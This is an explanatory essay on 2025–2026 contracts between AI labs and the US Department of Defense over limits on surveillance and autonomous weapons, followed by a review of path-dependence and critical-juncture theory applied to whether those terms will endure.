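# Whether early agreements between AI labs and the military become lasting rules

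## What AI labs and the military have agreed so far

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and can write, analyze documents, produce computer code and carry out tasks for users. A handful of companies, called AI labs, build the strongest models, and the US military has been among their customers since 2024. The military buys through the Department of Defense, commonly known as the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

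AI labs normally sell access to a model under a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with it. When the customer is a military, this raises the question of who decides what the model may do in war. Legislatures could decide, but in the United States the rules have so far come mostly from contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), meaning that the rules come from deals between the government and one company at a time and bind only the parties who signed. The deals are recent, the parties have already rewritten some of them, and much of the text is still secret.

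### Claude's route onto classified networks

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, was the first lab on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates its support for American forces to June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon, dates the start of defense and intelligence use to November 2024, through a partnership with Palantir Technologies. Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military, and Claude ran inside one of its products, the Maven Smart System. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in Maven during the 2026 war with Iran.

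The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms. Those companies had accepted Anthropic's usage policy, so its limits also applied to the Pentagon's use. In March 2025 Anthropic added Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can, for example, analyze documents marked Top Secret.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, contains the court's fuller account of the facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military platforms was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to enforce those two limits, because it could not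 directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

For about a year, the Pentagon raised no security objection to this arrangement. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security authorization for unclassified government work.

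### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could spend up to $200 million on each award but didn't commit to spending that much. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little prompting, for combat, intelligence and office work. Anthropic's agreement has an original term of two years, which ends in the summer of 2027.

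Tillipman identifies Anthropic's award as a prototype *other transaction* agreement, and notes that much of the reporting suggests the later deals took the same form. The form matters because most federal purchases instead follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a standard way of handling disputes. Under those rules, a contractor in a dispute with the government usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards, which is a weak position, but the contractor at least knows the procedure.

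The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not apply to other transaction agreements, and neither does the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the standard procedure for contract disputes. Within the limits of other federal law, the parties may include the usual clauses or leave them out. If they write nothing about who may terminate, how disputes are handled or which uses are off limits, no default terms apply. Two companies that sign this type of agreement with the same office in the same month can therefore have quite different rights. When soldiers get a model through an integrator such as Palantir, some of the relevant rights may be in a contract between the integrator and the lab, to which the government is not a party.

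### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to Defense Department staff. The platform opened on 9 December with Google's Gemini model (Arroyo 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). In the talks, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes.

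The Department of War (2026) made this demand general policy on 9 January, in a six-page AI strategy memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The court's chronology shows that the demand came first and the memo extended it to everyone, although Tillipman treats the memo as the origin of the conflict with Anthropic. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered that standard "any lawful use" language be added to any contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July 2026.

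Under such a clause, the law still binds the military, but the vendor's additional limits no longer apply. Because there is little law on military AI, much depends on who interprets it. Tillipman argues that the government is the first interpreter of what is lawful, and often the only one at the moment of use.

The rest of the memo explains why Hegseth had little patience for negotiated exceptions. He described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making a model behave as its makers intend). He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made that a primary criterion for purchases. He also wanted systems whose components the department could swap at commercial speed, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

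### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

He argued that lawful use is too weak a standard because a clause permitting every lawful use would permit mass domestic surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can combine them into a full picture of any person's life, for everyone at once, and the law has not yet adapted to that.

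Amodei made a narrower case against fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He granted that they may prove critical to national defense and argued only that current models are too unreliable to power them. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This objection could lapse as models improve, whereas his objection to surveillance would grow stronger.

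Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in either use, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*, but he objected to a company that would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Commanders answer to an elected president and to the law in a way that a vendor's executives do not, so in the Pentagon's view a vendor has no authority to impose even a sensible limit.

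Emil Michael, the under secretary who conducted the talks, added practical reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March, writing that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later court declaration, he explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the military it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits themselves, and the phone call does look more like an offer to relax a ban than a claim to approve missions. Still, an officer who needed an exception would have had to ask company executives for it in the middle of an operation, and it is reasonable for an army to refuse that.

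Michael's other complaints were weaker. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection to that use. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. The government retreated from this claim in court, since Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining issue was trust. The government's lawyer Sharon Swingle told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The worry is partly justified, because a company that refuses two uses this year could refuse a third next year, after the military has built its plans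 around the product. But it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a saboteur.

### The break of 27 February 2026

Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Hegseth then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and from the military's other suppliers. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

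The Pentagon sent new wording before the deadline. Anthropic refused it on 26 February, saying the wording made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that already relied on it would have up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

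The formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower than the post. The statute Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The designation lets the secretary exclude a supplier from those systems but gives him no power over a contractor's unrelated business. The government had never applied it to an American company. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day the letter reached Anthropic, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." The two sides may have been closer to agreeing on the wording than their public positions suggested.

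Anthropic sued, with mixed results. A California court ruled the President's and Hegseth's measures unlawful on 27 August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI reached its own agreement to put its models on classified networks. It published part of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two clauses on 2 March. Tillipman attributes the additions to public pressure. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and a boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal was rushed and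 "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI announced the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. They are worded differently in the contract.

| Subject | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI published | Who interprets OpenAI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | The Pentagon |
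| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, under listed laws. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased data | The Pentagon, which applies the listed laws and judges intent |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon, which writes the policy |
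| High-stakes decisions | No exception sought | No automated decision where the same authorities require a human one | The Pentagon |
| Technical control | None after installation | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | OpenAI, for as long as the Pentagon accepts it |

The difference is clearest in the weapons clause. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply regardless of law or policy. OpenAI's ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. No law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon needed no human control, the published clause would not apply to it.

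OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The clause requiring testing of autonomous systems cites the directive with a date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control and the reference to "applicable law" have no date. Unpublished sections may fix the date for these.

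The March clauses improve the limits on surveillance by explicitly mentioning the purchase of commercial data, Amodei's own example of a legal practice that AI makes dangerous. But Tillipman finds two weak points. The prohibition opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which may tie it to whatever the Pentagon thinks those laws allow. It also covers only intentional surveillance, so it might not cover a search that collects Americans' data incidentally during another task. OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but that assurance does not appear in either of the clauses OpenAI quoted.

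OpenAI's stronger argument rests on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the training and filters that can block a request, and says it can check for itself whether anyone has crossed its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable controls for Claude Gov. Its wording was firmer, but it could neither monitor the military's use of the model nor interrupt it, so OpenAI argued that its own agreement had more guardrails.

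It is uncertain whether these safeguards can hold. Tillipman asks which provision controls if the filters block a use that "all lawful purposes" would allow. The January memo demanded models free of usage constraints, which suggests the Pentagon would put "all lawful purposes" first. Altman told his staff he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that its tolerance would depend on the quality of the models. OpenAI can also terminate the contract, but only after a breach. A lab's right to withdraw may also offer less protection than it appears to. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

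Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quoted a description of OpenAI's agreement as the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". That may well be true of the February wording, but it cannot be true of the whole present agreement, because OpenAI and the Pentagon added the surveillance clauses three days after Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to make its terms available to every lab and did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether other companies had received terms that he had not offered Anthropic.

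### From four companies to eight

xAI agreed to put Grok on classified systems before OpenAI reached its own deal, as Axios reported on 23 February, four days before the break with Anthropic. Google also reached a classified agreement. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published on 1 May, names SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight may deploy on networks for secret data and on the more restricted tier above them, "for lawful operational use".

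The list includes different kinds of supplier. Microsoft and Amazon provide infrastructure as well as AI, and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had yet to release a model to the public when Warren wrote in July. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the eight were on contract and others were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Michael told CNBC the same day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

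Most of the terms the companies accepted are unknown. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as one "for lawful use". One of the eight companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). This suggests that "any lawful use" still leaves room for added conditions. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, any differences among them, and confirmation that OpenAI's terms in May matched those it had published in February. She complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing beyond the phrase about lawful use, despite earlier requests from Congress.

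Anthropic is not on the list, but it worked with the government while it was formally excluded. In April it announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials on it before anyone outside the company had access. According to news reports cited by the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were deploying Mythos that same month.

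### What the released contracts contain

The fullest view of the agreements came on 8 September 2026. The Intercept, a news site, had obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the four agreements of July 2025 and some later amendments.

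The four agreements were closer to partnerships than to software sales. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provided for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could brief the labs on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join tabletop exercises (simulated scenarios played out around a table), and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that having the labs forecast these risks is a conflict of interest, since it lets the seller define the danger of its own product.

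All four contracts also name autonomous systems among the areas in which the labs' models would improve. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI say they observe. The phrase is in some tension with the labs' public statements, including Anthropic's, but it does not prove a contradiction, because many autonomous systems are not weapons and Anthropic's usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

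The documents released on OpenAI's agreement of 27 February include a new clause that provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in regional combat commands and theaters of operations. This matches OpenAI's promise of cleared staff "in the loop", but the clause describes them as helping personnel install and use the system, which is a different job from checking on it. The government blacked out all the text of a section headed "System Oversight", which might have shown how much control OpenAI has. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

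The most disputed page concerns how often a model declines requests. Sam Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an amendment to OpenAI's prototype contract. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number. OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesman said the page was an early Pentagon draft, OpenAI had rejected the language, and the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon also says the page was a draft.

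The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the page came from the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the signed text. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked in writing for a model that would rarely refuse. Weeks later, it signed an agreement whose main protection, according to OpenAI, is the safety stack that produces refusals.

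## How an early choice can bind later ones

Economists and political scientists use the term path dependence for a process in which, under certain conditions, an early choice makes later moves in the same direction more attractive and reversal harder, until hardly anyone considers going back. This theory gives some reason to think the AI agreements could still matter in twenty years, even though the parties rewrote some of the terms within days.

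In its loose sense, path dependence means that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues for a stricter sense taken from the political scientist Margaret Levi, in which turning back is very difficult once a country has started down a track. Levi compares this to climbing a tree, where climbers can cross from one branch to another but tend to stay on the branch where they started.

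The sociologist James Mahoney adds a condition, which *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes. The early events must be contingent, meaning that prior conditions cannot explain them, and the process acquires what Mahoney calls inertia only after those events. This excludes many sequences that look path-dependent. For example, if a town stands on the only harbor along a coast, the harbor explains the town's location, regardless of who landed first.

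### Periods when choices count for more

Institutions here are rules and organizations that outlast the people who set them up. Most of the time, law, money, habit and organized interests leave the people in charge of them little choice. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines critical junctures as relatively short periods with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome". During these periods the usual constraints loosen, and powerful people have more options and make decisions with larger consequences.

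A critical juncture is short relative to what follows it. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. A period can also be critical for one institution and not for another. A crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged, so calling a period critical means little without naming the institution.

Two earlier definitions differ from this one. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, Collier and Collier (1991) set out a framework for their study of how eight Latin American states brought organized labor into politics. They defined a critical juncture as "a period of significant change" that takes distinct forms in different countries and, they hypothesized, produces distinct legacies. Mahoney, who compared the countries of Central America, defined it as a "choice point" at which actors adopt one of two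 or more available options. Each later step makes it harder to return to the point where the alternatives were still open.

Collier and Collier include change in their definition of a critical juncture, and later work in their tradition strictly requires a legacy. Collier and Munck (2017) write in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, "no legacy, no critical juncture". Mahoney puts more emphasis on the choice itself. Capoccia and Kelemen do not require any change, so if powerful people had a real chance to alter an institution but narrowly decided to restore it, Capoccia and Kelemen still consider the period critical and call it a near miss.

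The definitions also differ in how soon anyone can apply them. If a critical juncture must leave a legacy, an observer has to wait for the legacy to appear, and it is unclear how long. Collier and Munck describe a dispute over the market reforms that Latin American governments made in the 1980s and 1990s. Kenneth Roberts argued that these reforms were a critical juncture for the region's party systems, while Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman thought it was still too early to tell. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is easier to apply to recent events, because evidence of the options people had is available almost at once. But it also requires that choices matter less after the juncture than during it, so any judgment about a period that ended a few months ago is provisional.

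Scholars also disagree about how free the choices are. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in treating contingency as the study of what happened in the context of what could have happened. Contingent choices in this sense are not random, and people make real choices among options limited by prior conditions. Other scholars put more weight on the prior conditions. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, for example, argue that differences between countries before a common shock combine with the choices made during it to make the countries diverge later.

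Britain's Reform Act of 1832 shows why explaining a reform requires looking at both long-standing pressures and political decisions. In Thomas Ertman's account, which Capoccia summarizes, both the public and the elite had demanded parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century without getting it. Those demands explain why reform was an option, but not why it came when it did. Ertman attributes the reforms of 1827 to 1835, the 1832 Act among them, to a series of political decisions in those years, including personal choices by the politicians Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington.

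### How critical a juncture was

Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a way to compare junctures. The first part is the "probability jump": how far the juncture raised the probability of the outcome, and how close to certainty it left it. The second is "temporal leverage", the duration of the juncture's impact relative to the duration of the juncture itself. They combine the two in a formula:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

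P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from automatically ranking highest.

Suppose that one year of decisions raises the probability of an outcome twenty years later from 0.1 to 0.6. The probability part is 0.5 divided by 1.51, or 0.33. The time part is ln 20, about 3, so the score is about 1. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 over the same period would score about 0.14, roughly a seventh as much. Short-lived effects also score lower. If the time from the juncture to the outcome is no longer than the juncture itself, the logarithm is zero or negative, so the score cannot be positive however much the probability rises.

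Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to past events. The formula is useful because people who disagree have to say whether they disagree about the jump or the duration. Measuring the jump from the lowest probability during the juncture also lets near misses count. An institution whose chance of survival fell to 0.3 in a crisis and recovered to 0.9 has had a large probability jump, even though it looks the same as before.

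Their best illustration comes from the European Union. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges gained an ally in their domestic disputes, litigants used European law to challenge national policies, and the European court received a steady flow of cases from which to build its doctrine. Each group, pursuing its own interest, gave the others more reason to use the procedure.

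The court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 established that European law gives individuals rights directly and overrides national law, but Capoccia and Kelemen rate them as much less critical. The court always had an interest in expanding European law and plenty of cases in which to do it, so it might well have made the same rulings later. National courts and governments also took until 1979 to accept the doctrines across the community. An obscure procedural clause that gives several parties a reason to keep using it can therefore matter more than a celebrated principle.

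### The urn model

Path dependence needs a mechanism that carries the effect of an early choice forward. The usual candidate is increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full.

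Red's expected final share starts at 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, and red's expected final share rises to 2/3. The expected final share always equals the current share, because the chance of adding a red ball equals the proportion of reds in the urn. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw changes red's share to (r + 1)/(n + 1) with probability r/n, and to r/(n + 1) otherwise. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is r/n.

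Once an urn has reached 50 balls of each color, one more red raises the expected share of red only from 1/2 to 51/101, or about half a percentage point. The first red draw raised it by almost 17 points, about 34 times as much, although the two draws are identical. The chance of ending with a red majority is 75% after a red first draw and 54% after one more red at 50 of each color.

An imbalance also becomes harder to correct with time. Restoring balance to an urn with two red balls and one blue takes one more blue ball. If the urn holds 200 reds and 100 blues, the proportions are the same but the correction takes 100 balls. Arthur makes a similar point about technology, that a subsidy of a given size does more to change the outcome early than late.

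Pierson notes that a run of the urn process might settle at 99.9% red, 0.01% red or anything in between, and that a hundred runs would probably produce a hundred different results. An urn with 50 balls of each color will very likely stay near an even split, so a mixture can become as entrenched as the dominance of one color. He suspects, however, that many social processes have only two stable outcomes, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right.

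That example also shows that the urn model leaves out differences in power. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers settle on a side through small accidents, such as a dog running into the road. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that the authorities in Paris ordered traffic to keep right in 1794, and that Napoleon's conquests then spread the rule across much of Europe. Every draw from the urn adds one ball, but institutions often begin with a decision by someone who can impose it. A government can outweigh many earlier choices at once or replace the process by which choices are made.

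### When institutions behave like the urn

Arthur identified four features that give a technology increasing returns. The economist Douglass North argued that institutions have these features too, and Pierson extended the argument to politics.

The first is set-up costs. A factory that has paid for its machines spreads the cost over every additional unit, so it has reason to keep making the same product. Establishing a new rule also takes money and effort, but past spending alone does not bind anyone. Economists tell people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money they cannot recover. Pierson points out that set-up costs protect an existing arrangement only if the earlier investment still yields benefits and any replacement would require large new investments before it did better. If replacing a rule takes only a week of lawyers' time, set-up costs will not protect it.

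Learning has a similar effect. People get better at using a system the longer they use it, and the skills they gain are worth less elsewhere. North gives the example of a society whose institutions reward piracy, where people will invest in becoming good pirates. Officials and contractors become expert in existing procedures, and a reform makes some of that expertise useless.

Coordination effects arise when each user gains from others making the same choice. Cars became more useful as roads, repair shops and fuel stations spread, and the growing number of drivers paid for more of them. A rule has these effects only if people benefit from following the same rule as others, as with a standard contract that every supplier already knows. Separately negotiated exceptions have much weaker coordination effects.

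The last of Arthur's four features is adaptive expectations. People try to back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Pierson finds this especially strong in politics, where second place may be worth nothing, so voters who don't want to waste their votes consider what other voters are likely to do. Expectations are also the most fragile of the four features, since a single visible defection can change them.

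All four must apply to the rule that might last. An organization may find a product very expensive to replace but the conditions on its use easy to rewrite. Evidence that a military depends on a particular AI model is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the terms of use will last.

Pierson adds political authority to the sources of increasing returns that Arthur and North discussed. People who make the rules can change them in their own favor, which gives them more power to do so again. A small initial advantage can then grow until the weaker side stops contesting it, and observers may mistake the lack of conflict for agreement.

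He also argues that political arrangements are usually harder to reverse than commercial ones. Unlike a badly run company, which loses customers to rivals, a badly designed agency seldom faces a competitor. Politics also has no equivalent of price to show that something is failing. The drawbacks of switching fall on current elected officials, while the benefits go to their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on what he called "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Lawmakers also deliberately make laws hard to repeal, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

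These obstacles strongly protect a constitutional provision that takes several supermajorities to amend, but they give little protection to a contract that expires in two years. Governments can also force a whole society to change course at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. Pierson thinks such changes are feasible mostly when switching costs are low and the main difficulty is getting everyone to move together. That difficulty is small when a large customer buys from a few suppliers.

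### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Lock-in occurs when the burden of switching keeps people in an arrangement even though a better one is available. The most famous alleged case is the QWERTY keyboard. In a 1985 paper, the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won in the late nineteenth century because of an early lead. Typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices, and offices bought the machines that typists already knew, so nobody gained by switching alone. David believed that the layout August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s was better, citing wartime US Navy tests in which retraining typists on it soon paid for itself.

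Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, disputed this evidence in 1990. They found that the Navy tests were badly controlled and reported signs that Dvorak had been involved in them. A government study in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists, and later research suggested that any advantage of Dvorak's layout was small. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced real competition from other layouts in its early decades.

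Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a worse keyboard, but it does less to weaken the claim that QWERTY won because of its early history. Another layout of about the same quality might have won with a different start, and QWERTY would still hold its position because millions have learned it. Computers now let users change layouts in the settings, but few do. This fits both David's account, because people would still have to relearn the keys, and the critics' account, because there may be little to gain. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence of lock-in but reasonable evidence of inertia, which can make an early settlement last whether or not a better one was available.

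In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general objection, which Pierson answers at length. They argued that it makes no sense to call a result inefficient if nobody could have known at the time that the choice was wrong. If people could have known, someone would have profited by backing the better option, since patents and capital markets reward investors who wait. Avoidable inefficiency should therefore be rare.

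Pierson grants that this objection has considerable merit for firms choosing between products, but no one can patent a good constitution and profit from it. He replies that whether anyone could have known better is irrelevant to explaining why a society took one course. He also observes that the objection assumes the institutions that make markets work, such as property rights, and cannot explain how they arose.

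Pierson makes the stronger argument about institutions in this exchange, but it contains an exception that matters for military affairs. He allows that competition may be a helpful model in international relations. An army that keeps an inferior arrangement for long enough risks falling behind a rival, so it faces more pressure to correct mistakes than a pension agency does. But that pressure is only toward changes that improve military strength, so it won't correct a rule whose benefits go to someone else, such as one that protects the public from surveillance.

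### Change without a break

In the urn model, the proportions settle and then hardly move, but real institutions keep changing. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, raised this difficulty, and Pierson accepts it as a "sensible and useful challenge". He answers that change continues within bounds until something erodes or overwhelms the processes that sustain the arrangement. Both scholars recommend identifying those processes, because they indicate what could end the arrangement. For example, a rule that survives because everybody expects it to could end if expectations change, and a rule that depends on a powerful sponsor could end if the sponsor is defeated.

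Kathleen Thelen and others later developed a rival model, in which small changes add up to a transformation without any critical juncture. In layering, people who cannot remove an old rule add new ones around it, which gradually take over its function. In drift, the rule stays the same while circumstances change, as when a minimum wage fixed in dollars loses value to inflation. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. Thelen's example is German vocational training. In 1897 the government strengthened the craft associations that ran it, partly as a counterweight to the labor movement, and a century later unions were among the system's main supporters.

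In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen tied the form of change to whether defenders of the old rule can block its repeal and how much discretion people have in applying it. When defenders can block repeal, little discretion favors layering and wide discretion favors drift. When they can't, conversion is likely if discretion is wide, and opponents can replace the rule if it is narrow.

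A clause may stay in force word for word but lose its practical effect because the party that interprets it has changed its reading. Sometimes parties also replace a document every year but preserve its substance. How long a text remains in force therefore doesn't show whether a rule has lasted, unless someone also checks what people do under it.

The two models are rival explanations of any single outcome. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, describe the gradual kind of explanation as many small, ordinary causes pushing in the same direction. They leave open how often each kind is right. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, report the complaint that research on junctures neglects gradual change and relies too heavily on outside shocks. They noted in their 2017 essay that small steps can add up to a critical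 juncture, which makes the two models harder to tell apart.

Even an arrangement with a 95% chance of surviving each year has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty years. Collier and Collier treat the eventual end of a legacy as inevitable, and as something the analyst should explain along with its beginning. A pattern of conflict can also endure. In Collier and Munck's example, Argentina from the 1950s to the 1970s, governments kept falling, but the struggle over Peronism that brought them down kept the same structure. By analogy, two parties that renegotiate their terms every year may have a lasting agreement about how to decide them, even if none of the terms survive.

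### Telling an early choice from other causes

Persistence alone does not prove path dependence. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). She found 58 since the 1830s, and 26 were still above the threshold when she wrote. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades, and ten were still there. Pierson reads this as strong evidence of increasing returns. It is strong evidence of durability, but the associations may have lasted because Americans continued to want what they offered. Even so, three quarters of the groups founded before 1900 had dropped below the threshold.

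The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called an influence that operates year after year a constant cause. Collier and Munck treat such causes as the main rival explanation to any claim that an early event left a legacy. In Latin America, workers in isolated mines and oilfields tended to strike often, so a country with many such sites could have a militant labor movement for decades, whatever happened when its unions first entered politics. America's weak passenger railways may also have a constant cause. *Path dependency and contingency* traces them to the highway program of the 1950s, but long distances and spread-out cities also put trains at a disadvantage every year.

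Armed forces have a standing reason to refuse limits set by a vendor, so if they still refuse them in 2046, that would not show that the contracts of 2026 had bound anyone. The early contracts would have bound later choices only if different contracts would have led to a different outcome.

Capoccia and Kelemen insist on plausible counterfactuals, to guard against fantasy. The alternative should be an option that the people involved actually had, considered and narrowly rejected. The historian should change as little else as possible, and should not trace the consequences so far ahead that other conditions could not have stayed the same. Letters, minutes and drafts often document rejected options as fully as the chosen one. The draft clauses that Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged until early March 2026 are this kind of evidence.

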